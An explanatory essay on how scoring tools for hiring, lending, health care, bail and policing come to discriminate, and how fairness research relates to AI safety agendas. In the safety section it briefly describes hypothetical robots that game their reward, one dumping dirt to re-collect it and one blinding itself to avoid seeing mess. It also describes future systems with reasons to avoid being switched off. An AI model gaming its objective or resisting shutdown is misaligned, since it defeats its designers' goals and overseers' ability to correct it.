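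Narayanan now thinks that this focus drew attention away from whether the tools work. Makers of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tried one video-interview tool, it gave the same recording a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like that might treat men and women alike and still be useless for choosing employees. His objection also applies to the mortgage story, where people ask whether the algorithm is fair to Black applicants but not how well it predicts repayment.

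### Discrimination in the early safety agendas

While this community was forming, AI safety researchers were drawing up their own lists of problems. The best-known early list is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first came out in a magazine in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Its short-term priorities include unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the verification and security of software. No item on the list deals with discriminatory decision tools or with making models understandable. The paper mentions that automation might widen income gaps along lines of race, class and gender, and it describes finance and insurance as markets that AI could disrupt.

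Russell and colleagues called their examples incomplete, and one of their headings, "validity", could have covered the mortgage tool. Under it they ask whether a system that meets its formal requirements may still behave badly. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. A bank makes a similar mistake if it wants sound and lawful lending but asks for the best prediction of past repayment, though Russell and colleagues did not draw this comparison.

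Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) came closer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Early on, they express strong support for work on fairness but set it aside to focus on accidents. They illustrate their five problems with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room, or one that disables its own vision to earn its reward for a tidy office. Near the end, they list fairness and transparency under "Related Problems in Safety", with a one-line question for each and references to others' work. They call research on these topics urgent and expect it to overlap fruitfully with their own. In 2016, safety researchers of this school therefore counted discrimination as a safety problem but left the work on it to others.

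The reasons "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives for concentrating on accidents fit scoring tools badly. The paper observes that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", in contrast to machines that control industrial processes. That may be true of speech systems, but the program at St George's also only recommended whom to interview, and dozens of applicants a year may have lost their chance because of it. A recommendation becomes the decision once an institution applies a cut-off to the score and no longer looks at the form.

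"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind and the system did something harmful and unexpected. Oddly, this definition covers the bank in the mortgage story but not St George's. The bank wanted a lending system that ignored race and got one that didn't. At St George's, the harm came from the program doing what Franglen wanted, which was to agree with the selection panel.

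Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, make this objection in general terms. They argue that too much safety research is about the developer's control over a system, as if the developer's intentions were always good and the only danger were a departure from them. One of their cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. But Uber's managers also rarely used the means they had to check whether the people in its test cars were paying attention, and federal investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The other cases are a Tesla crash, a privacy lawsuit against Netflix and IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment. None of the cases concerns a scoring tool, but the silence of the staff at St George's would have supported the argument just as well.

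By 2017 the worry was better established in the AI safety community. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the 2015 open letter, ran a series of articles on the AI safety research it funded. One of these, *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington* (Davey, 2017), used COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, as its example of a "black box". As in the mortgage story, outsiders had found the disparity by examining the tool's results.

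### Is discrimination a safety problem?

Some people see discriminatory scoring tools and dangerous future machines as the same problem. A builder cannot write down everything he wants, so he gives the program a measurable target. The program learns to meet the target by any method that works, and nobody sees which method it uses. The bank's model learns to use old addresses, and the cleaning robot learns that it has no mess to report if it cannot see. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) treats both kinds of case as one subject. If this view is right, scoring tools give safety researchers a small, existing example of the problem, with victims and court records to study.

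The analogy holds for the choice of target and the difficulty of seeing inside, but not for what the system does next. A scoring tool only returns a number, and the bank can switch it off without resistance. The long-term part of Russell and colleagues' agenda is about systems that would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because they could not otherwise finish their task. Right after the section with the mortgage story, Bostrom and Yudkowsky call the safety of AI with general abilities "a qualitatively different class of problem", because such a system would act in situations its designers had never imagined. The designers could not list its good and bad actions in advance, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do, which is a much broader question than why an applicant was refused.

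The two kinds of work also differ in that success at one would leave much of the other undone. Suppose the bank gave its model the ideal target and the model predicted every applicant's repayment perfectly. If one group had lower incomes and defaulted more often, the model would still refuse a larger share of that group, and people would still disagree about whether that was fair. Conversely, a machine that endangered everybody equally would pass every comparison between groups.

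Much of the public dispute has been about attention and money. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar complaint and notes that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $336 million to AI safety research. That figure is evidence of a distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The other side complains that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to act on. This was never quite fair, since fairness research began with a ratio of refusal rates, and Narayanan criticizes it for nearly the opposite reason, that it was too fond of neat formulas.

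Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now on matters such as algorithmic bias could shape what happens with much more capable systems, and that people working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting. This is a good argument for the two camps to talk to each other, but it doesn't show that discrimination and loss of control have the same solution, and the two problems may still need different methods.

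In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety. They found that most dealt with practical faults in existing systems rather than human extinction, and argued for a broad idea of safety that would welcome people motivated by concerns other than extinction. But discrimination is not among the eight types of risk into which they sorted the papers. The largest type is noise and outliers in data, and the "black box" problem appears under a lack of monitoring. Discrimination is missing partly because they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on racial gaps in lending would have turned up only if it used one of them. The review shows that safety research is broader than its reputation, but provides little evidence about whether fairness belongs in the field.

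Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the distance between the safety and ethics camps in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword into 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics (which includes fairness) and 609 on both. Of the collaborations, 83 percent stayed within one camp. Individual researchers were less divided than this suggests, since about half of the 4,564 with at least two papers had a record that matched keywords from both lists.

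Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 papers from the two fields engaged with the other field. About 95 percent were classed as disengagement. They describe this category as a refusal to deal with the dispute, but it also includes papers that never mention the other field, and a researcher presenting a new test for lending bias has no particular need to discuss superintelligence. The figure is better evidence of a division of labor than of hostility. Only 32 papers were classed as outright confrontation.

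Fairness and safety researchers share an interest in transparency. Fairness researchers want people to be able to understand decisions about them, and safety researchers study what goes on inside neural networks, which they call interpretability. A method that could reliably detect when a network relies on old addresses would be useful to both.

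## How biased records produce a biased model

The mortgage story does not explain how the bank's algorithm came to reject Black applicants. People often blame biased data for such results, which can mean that the bank chose the wrong outcome to predict, recorded it badly, or kept records on only some of the people who applied. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) likewise links different harms to different stages of building and using a model.

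The best-known account of these faults is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; final version 2016). *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) summarizes it for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. The essay goes through the steps of building a model and identifies where discrimination can enter without anyone intending it. It can enter when the builder chooses what to predict. The examples he collects may carry past prejudice or leave out part of the population, and the features may describe some groups too coarsely. A model can also rely on proxies, which cause trouble even when every record is accurate. An employer could exploit any of this on purpose, but Barocas and Selbst worry less about that because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer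 would gain little by hiding it in a model.

### The choice of what to predict

An employer who wants a model to find good applicants has to replace "good" with something measurable, such as sales, a supervisor's rating or years with the firm. Reasonable people will disagree about the choice, and it can affect groups differently. If women leave a firm early because their colleagues treat them badly, a model that predicts years with the firm will give women lower scores.

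The clearest evidence of what this choice can do comes from health care. Many American hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial models to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had unusual access to the model's inputs, label and scores, and to data on the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

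The model did not receive patients' race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurers record carefully and which usually rise with illness. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

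The gap arose because illness costs money only when somebody treats it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care from earlier research, including problems with transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

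To measure the effect on the program, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance. In a more realistic test, they trained new models on the same kind of features with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1 percent Black when the label was total cost and 26.7 percent Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The illness label was less useful for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent under the cost label.

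The doctors who made the final decisions did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Labels that copy earlier decisions

A builder who has no good measure of the outcome may use past decisions as labels, as Franglen did at St George's. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will score applicants with such degrees lower. Similarly, if supervisors rate disabled workers below equally productive colleagues, a model trained on those performance ratings will predict worse performance from disabled applicants.

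As at St George's, a model can match its labels closely and still be biased. Builders usually test a model on records held back from training. If the same prejudiced supervisors labelled those records, a model that has learned their prejudice will score better than one that hasn't. Barocas notes in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that such models would seem to perform well by standard methods.

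Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a well-known case of a model that learned from a company's hiring history. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. Starting in 2014, a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models rated applicants from one to five stars. They learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and recognized about 50,000 terms. They marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

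Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the team could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its output.

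The small number of women in the data does not fully explain the tool's behavior, although people often cite it as the reason. Suppose a firm had 900 résumés from men and 100 from women, and hired 20 percent of each group. The word "women's" would not help predict who got hired, and a fitted model would give it a weight close to zero. For the weight to be clearly negative, the firm must have hired a smaller share of the women, or the label must have favored résumés that resembled those of earlier applicants. Dastin does not report what the label was, so the case is weaker evidence about the mechanism than its fame suggests, though it is better evidence that deleting a few words does not guarantee an unbiased model.

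### Labels that miss part of the outcome

Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their records show only the people the police caught. Suppose that 1,000 people from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside leave jail, and that 300 in each group commit another offense. Police patrol Eastside more heavily and arrest 50 percent of its reoffenders, but only 30 percent of Westside's. The records therefore show 150 rearrests (15 percent) in Eastside and 90 (9 percent) in Westside.

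Suppose also that half the people in each group are young, and that young people reoffend twice as often as older ones. A model that receives age and neighborhood would learn these scores:

| Group of 500 people | Reoffend | Rearrested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside, young | 200 | 100 | 20% |
| Eastside, older | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| Westside, young | 200 | 60 | 12% |
| Westside, older | 100 | 30 | 6% |

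If the court detains everyone who scores at least 15 percent, it detains the young people of Eastside and nobody from Westside, even though young people in both places reoffend equally often. If the cut-off is 10 percent, it also detains the older people of Eastside, who are half as likely to reoffend as the young people of Westside.

Suppose the court checks the tool against the next year's records. If policing has not changed, 20 percent of the young people from Eastside are rearrested, as the tool predicted, and the other three scores match as well. The tool therefore passes a calibration test for each neighborhood. Eastside's higher base rate in the records even seems to justify its higher scores. The fault comes from police catching different shares of reoffenders in the two neighborhoods. If they caught 40 percent in both, the scores would be too low for everybody by the same proportion.

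Without the neighborhood, the model would give all young people 16 percent and all older people 8 percent. It would predict rearrests less accurately and reoffending more accurately. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a general version of this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They call a systematic error in how the label measures the outcome label bias. They show that, in simple linear cases, a builder should drop a feature if, after accounting for the model's other features, it goes up with the recorded label but down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

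A model that receives both neighborhood and past arrests can easily give a higher score to the person who has probably offended less. If police catch half of all offenses in Eastside and 30 percent in Westside, three arrests suggest about six offenses in Eastside and about ten in Westside. Of two people with three arrests each, the one from Westside has probably offended more. But a model that predicts arrests will give the higher score to the one from Eastside, because the police there are more likely to catch him next time. Dropping the neighborhood would not remove all the bias, since people from Eastside would still have longer arrest records for the same behavior.

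Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also examined 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They had data on rearrests but not on actual offenses, which they simulated under a range of assumptions about how crime varies by neighborhood. A model builder can learn from their study when leaving out the neighborhood would help, but not whether it would help in that county.

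### People whose outcomes nobody saw

Some records are accurate but include too few people from certain groups. Barocas and Selbst give the example of a firm with only a few older employees, who succeed with different credentials and backgrounds from the younger majority. A model fitted to all the employees will mostly learn what distinguishes successful younger ones. It may then undervalue an older applicant with the right experience, even if the firm has rated every employee fairly.

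In lending and bail, as in Household's data, the institution's own decisions determine whose outcomes it sees. Suppose Ruth's bank expects 94 of every 100 applicants with her score to repay, but 99 actually would. Because the bank refuses them all, it will not discover its mistake. If it is too optimistic about people just above the cut-off, their defaults will appear in next year's data, and it can correct the error.

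Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and studied it in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. The missing outcomes can leave a group's true rate very uncertain. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants from one group and 12 of them reoffend. If none of the other 40 would have reoffended, the group's rate is 12 percent, and if all of them would have, it is 52 percent. In another group the judge releases 90 of 100 and 18 reoffend, so that group's rate is between 18 and 28 percent. Among those released, 20 percent reoffended in both groups, but either group could have the higher rate overall.

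Jailed defendants may differ from released ones with the same recorded features, because judges also react to things that nobody writes down, such as how a defendant behaves in court. A builder who assumes the two groups are alike ignores this private information, which *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail, which the defendant then pays or does not pay. Some outcomes are therefore missing because a defendant was poor, even though the judge was willing to release him.

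### Decisions that create the next records

When an institution refits its model every year, the model's earlier decisions affect what it learns next. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, where software scores places rather than people and police patrol the places with high scores.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they made by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm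 would have sent patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate.

They also simulated what would happen if patrols found more crime wherever they went. Each time the algorithm selected a place, they added 20 percent to the crimes recorded there and fed the new total back in. The algorithm's predictions for the selected places rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

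One weakness of the comparison with the survey is its assumption that drug users commit their drug crimes where they live, which Lum states in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. If people buy drugs in a few places and use them at home, some of the concentration in the police records is real. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use PredPol's predictions. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company said that it did not predict drug crimes at all, because police can enforce those laws selectively. This is a fair defense of the product, but by giving that reason the company concedes that drug-crime records can be biased.

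Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why the loop occurs. They imagine an urn with one ball for every recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching area and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same color. When the urn contains n_A red and n_B black balls, and a patrol finds a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B, the probability that the next new ball is red is

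n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

The counts n_A and n_B should not affect an estimate of how much crime each area has, but they do because they determine where the officer goes. If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value that depends on the initial records. If the rate is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, essentially every patrol goes to B in the long run, though B has only about 52 percent of the crime.

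Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to simulate how police patrols would be divided between two areas of Oakland. Based on estimates of drug use, the area with more drug use should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the model sent it 100 percent. They then added crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where patrols go, and gave them equal weight. This reduced the error but did not remove it.

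They also found a fix. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the police should expect nine times as many records from A as from B even when the areas have equal crime. The police can therefore discard 90 percent of the records of crimes patrols discover in A and 10 percent of those from B. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm then settled around the correct rates. The fix requires no access to the model's internals, but it assumes that a patrol finds crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers stop more people in A than in B for the same behavior, discarding records according to the number of patrols will not correct the difference.

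Lending has a feedback loop too, but it comes from missing records rather than from the kind of evidence that patrols create against an area. An applicant who is refused a loan loses a chance to build a good credit record, so the next lender has less information about her when she applies again.

### Features that describe one group less well

A model trained on correct labels for everyone can still make more mistakes about one group if the features contain less information about that group's members. Barocas and Selbst discuss employers who rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's college. A degree from a famous college may be weak evidence that someone can do the job, and members of some protected groups graduate from such colleges less often. These employers will overlook more of those groups' capable members unless they pay for better information, such as a test of the actual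 work.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured this effect in American mortgage lending. They linked the credit files of 50 million anonymous consumers to property records, data on lenders, and a marketing file that helped identify minority and low-income applicants. To learn whether refused mortgage applicants were good risks, they checked whether the applicants defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, default on other debts was closely related to default on the mortgage.

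Blattner and Nelson judged a widely used credit score by how often it ranked a person who later defaulted as riskier than one who did not. By this measure, the score was 7 percent less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent less accurate for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight in the fitting reduced the difference much. About half of the difference came from the contents of these applicants' credit files, which covered fewer and less varied loans over fewer years, or contained past defaults. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on file, and Blattner and Nelson attribute it to differences in how lenders report defaults and in how predictable default is.

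A noisy score can hurt a good applicant even if it is right on average. A sensible lender does not take such a score at face value but moves its estimate toward the average for similar applicants:

estimated risk = average + w × (risk suggested by the score − average)

Here w is the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose the average risk of default is 6 percent, an applicant's score suggests 3 percent, and the bank lends up to 4 percent. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true risk, w is 0.8, the estimate is 3.6 percent and the applicant gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants. For a minority applicant with the same score, this lowers w to about 0.45 and raises the estimate to 4.6 percent, so the bank refuses the loan. If the cut-off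 were above the average risk, the same noise would help some high-risk applicants get loans.

In their simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise roughly halved the gaps in approval rates and in misallocated credit. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom an efficient lender should have accepted. The simulation holds the true risks fixed and ignores interest rates, so these results are rougher than the measured differences in accuracy. They still give a reason to improve the files as well as the models. A lender might count records that credit bureaus miss, such as rent payments, if those records predict repayment.

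### What the repairs assume

Reweighing changes how much each record counts when the builder fits the model. In the Eastside example, 12 percent of people across the two neighborhoods were rearrested. The builder could count each rearrest in Eastside as 0.8 of a record and each one in Westside as 1.33, and adjust the other records slightly to keep the totals the same. Both neighborhoods then have 120 weighted rearrests among 1,000 people, and the model learns a rate of 12 percent for each.

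Relabelling changes the records. The builder might mark 30 of Eastside's rearrests as "not rearrested" and 30 people from Westside as "rearrested", usually choosing people whose scores are closest to the model's cutoff. This also gives each group 120 people marked as rearrested. But the police missed 210 reoffenders in Westside, and the file doesn't identify them. The builder will choose Westside people who resemble those the police caught, which helps only if the reoffenders the police missed were similar.

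Both methods work in this example because the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Suppose instead that only 180 people from Westside had reoffended and that police had caught half of the reoffenders in both places. The records would again show 150 and 90 rearrests. Reweighing would again produce 12 percent for each group, but would now hide a real difference. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from such data alone and recommends experiments, expert review and comparison with other outcomes. Cofone, writing alone in 2019, argued that the law should encourage builders to modify the data, since blocking sensitive features does not work. That may be good policy where independent evidence shows that the groups are alike, or where a legislature wants equal results anyway, but reweighing the data cannot show whether the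 groups are alike.

Better measurement avoids this guesswork. Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with illness because the hospital had records of both. But a chronic condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may still look healthier than they are. Under the STANDING Together recommendations, published as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* in December 2024, people who prepare a dataset should explain who chose its labels and how, and flag risky ones, such as cost used in place of need. Although flagging a label doesn't correct it, it lets later developers know not to trust it.

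The simplest way to fill in missing outcomes is to create some. Ruth's bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants with her score and see how many default, expecting about six. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment, so researchers compare judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 80. An evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the ten whom the model ranks as riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method, called contraction, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) credits them with showing that algorithms could beat some judges at reducing reoffending. The method can't show whether the ten defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have reoffended.

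*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in outcomes that were never observed. If many judges consistently refuse to release a certain kind of defendant, the model's builder assumes that those defendants would have reoffended and labels them that way. This is sensible if the judges know something that isn't in the file, but if they share a prejudice, the labels will reflect it.

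More recent work tries to state exactly what an evaluator can conclude. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who improved on earlier rules of thumb and tested their estimates in a real criminal-justice setting. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines which combinations of accuracy and fairness a tool could achieve when some outcomes are missing. If the judge had information that isn't in the file, the study can give only a range of answers, and only for certain measures of error. A single answer requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that everyone had a real chance of release. The second assumption is false for defendants whom the law makes ineligible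 for bail.

### When the records are right

The hospital's records accurately showed that insurers spent less on Black patients. They were misleading only as a measure of illness, so a better label could fix much of the problem. In other cases, the institution has measured exactly what it wants to know, and the groups differ because of past injustice.

Suppose lenders in the 1960s refused mortgages to Black families, who built up less wealth as a result. Their grandchildren now apply for loans with less family money behind them, and 10 percent of them default, compared with 5 percent of white applicants with the same income. Every label is correct, and a larger sample or more information about each applicant would only confirm the difference. Barocas and Selbst observe that discrimination law handles such "too good" models poorly, because it often lets an employer justify a harmful test by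 showing that it predicts job performance.

The builder could try to replace the labels with what would have happened in a fair world. Barocas points out that it is difficult to know how someone would have performed under other circumstances. Even a perfect estimate would not help the bank predict repayment in this world. If the bank entered a 5 percent risk for the grandchildren, 10 percent of them would still default, and those who did would be left with debts and damaged credit records.

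The bank might still lend to the grandchildren and accept the losses, or the government might guarantee the loans. If neither does, the grandchildren bear the burden by being refused. Correcting the data can't determine who should bear it, because the records are equally accurate in each case. Barocas and Selbst trace the legal side of this disagreement to two views of what discrimination law is for. One is that it should stop institutions from classifying people by race or sex, and the other is that it should also undo the lower position in which past discrimination left some groups.

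## How a model can discriminate by race or sex without being given either

A model can still discriminate by race or sex when the protected attribute is deleted from the records before fitting, because the remaining features may carry the same information. The model will use that information wherever it helps predict the label. Researchers call deleting the attribute to prevent discrimination "fairness through unawareness". It does guarantee that two applicants with the same answers get the same score whatever their race or sex, which would have ruled out Household's seven points and the weights at St George's.

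### What the other features still reveal

Suppose a bank has records of 200 borrowers, 100 from a group called the Greens and 100 from a group called the Blues. Ten percent of the Greens and 20 percent of the Blues defaulted. Ninety Greens and 10 Blues live in the Hilltop postcode, and the other 10 Greens and 90 Blues live in the Riverside postcode. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both postcodes. The bank deletes each borrower's group from the records and fits a model that predicts default from postcode alone.

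Hilltop's records contain nine defaults by Greens and two by Blues, so the model predicts a risk of 11 percent for everyone there. Riverside's contain one default by a Green and 18 by Blues, so it predicts 19 percent. If the bank lends up to a risk of 15 percent, it approves everyone in Hilltop, 90 Greens and 10 Blues, and nobody in Riverside. If it had kept the group on file, it would have approved all 100 Greens and no Blues. Deleting the attribute moved ten loans from Greens to Blues and left most of the gap in place.

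The same calculation works for any set of features:

E[Y | X] = Σₐ P(a | X) × E[Y | X, a]

Y is the label (1 for default, 0 for repayment), X is the features, and a is the group. The left side is the default rate among people with features X, which is what the model estimates. On the right, P(a | X) is the share of those people who belong to group a, and E[Y | X, a] is the default rate among them. For Hilltop this gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. The model can get this result by averaging Hilltop's records, which depend on who lives there, without guessing anybody's group.

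The problem does not arise in two cases. The first is when the features reveal nothing about group, so P(a | X) is the same for everyone. In Alder, that would mean an even mix of Greens and Blues in both postcodes and a prediction of 15 percent for all. The second is when group makes no difference to default once the features are known. Inferring group would then not improve the model's predictions, which is one possible reason why Fair Isaac's two scorecards for Household gave the same results.

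The bank could delete the postcode too, but many weak clues together can replace a strong one. Suppose that 60 percent of Greens and 40 percent of Blues answer yes to some question. A guess at a person's group based on that answer is right 60 percent of the time. With 21 such questions, a guess based on the majority of the answers is right about 83 percent of the time, and with 101 questions about 98 percent, if the answers are otherwise unrelated. Real answers overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly. Ruth's scorecard has only five features, but a lender that buys data on shopping or browsing may have hundreds.

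### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called such duplicates redundant encodings. An attribute has one if some test on the other data is, in practice, equivalent to a test for the attribute itself. In their example, deleting the fields for a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had predicted whether men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends. The encoding can have an effect even if nobody at the company knows it exists.

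Dwork and colleagues were responding partly to a 2010 newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, with names such as "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One used these groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The researchers wanted a guarantee that would hold even if nobody trusted the bank or knew how it made its choices.

Their proposal starts with a distance d(x, y) between every two people, from 0 for people who are alike for the purpose at hand to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. The bank then assigns each person a probability of approval, p. For a simple yes-or-no decision, the rule is

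|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people. Within that limit the bank can pursue its own profit, and a computer can find its best policy efficiently. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil-rights organization to propose the distances, and wanted them to be public.

Ruth's case shows how demanding the rule is. With 55 points she has no chance of a loan, and with 60 she would be certain to get one, although her risk of default would differ by less than one percentage point. If a regulator set the distance between two such applicants at 0.1, their chances of a loan could differ by at most ten percentage points. Any fixed cut-off breaks the rule for applicants just above and just below it, so the bank would have to run a lottery whose odds improve gradually with the score. Some applicants might find a lottery harder to accept than a cut-off.

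Unlike a requirement of equal approval rates, Dwork and colleagues' rule protects individuals. A lender that wanted to avoid Blues could approve them at the same rate as Greens but deliberately pick the Blues least likely to repay, then cite their defaults as justification. Under the rule, a Blue who is a good risk must have nearly the same chance of approval as an equally good Green.

Somebody has to define similarity, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) objects that this is not simple for policymakers and that what counts as similar in one setting may not in another. Dwork and colleagues had already conceded that justifying the distances was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggested starting from measures that institutions already use, such as credit scores, and acknowledged that comparing people from different groups may take human judgment. Starting from credit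 scores would not help in Alder, where the scores themselves separate Hilltop from Riverside.

A later proposal, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), requires only that similar subpopulations be treated similarly. It needs just a small random sample of the distances, so a panel of experts would have far fewer pairs to compare. The experts would still have to decide whether a Green nurse who rents resembles a Blue driver who owns his home. If they decide that the groups differ a lot, the rule permits very unequal results, a limitation that *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) also notes.

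### Features that would predict anyway

In Alder, postcode predicts default only because it reveals group. A second city, Birch, has the same number of Greens and Blues in each postcode. A factory in Birch's Riverside has closed, and people who live there often lose their jobs, whichever group they belong to.

| Default rate | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, Greens | 10% | 10% |
| Alder, Blues | 20% | 20% |
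| Birch, Greens | 11% | 19% |
| Birch, Blues | 11% | 19% |

A model fitted to postcode makes the same predictions in both cities, 11 and 19 percent, and the bank approves the same 90 Greens and 10 Blues. An investigator who has the postcodes, scores and defaults still could not tell the cities apart without knowing who is Green and who is Blue.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) bases its definition on this difference. Under it, a bank commits proxy discrimination if it uses a neutral feature that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it is linked to the protected attribute. The test is to add the attribute to the model and see whether the feature still predicts the outcome. Once the model includes group, postcode no longer helps predict the outcome in Alder but is as useful as before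 in Birch.

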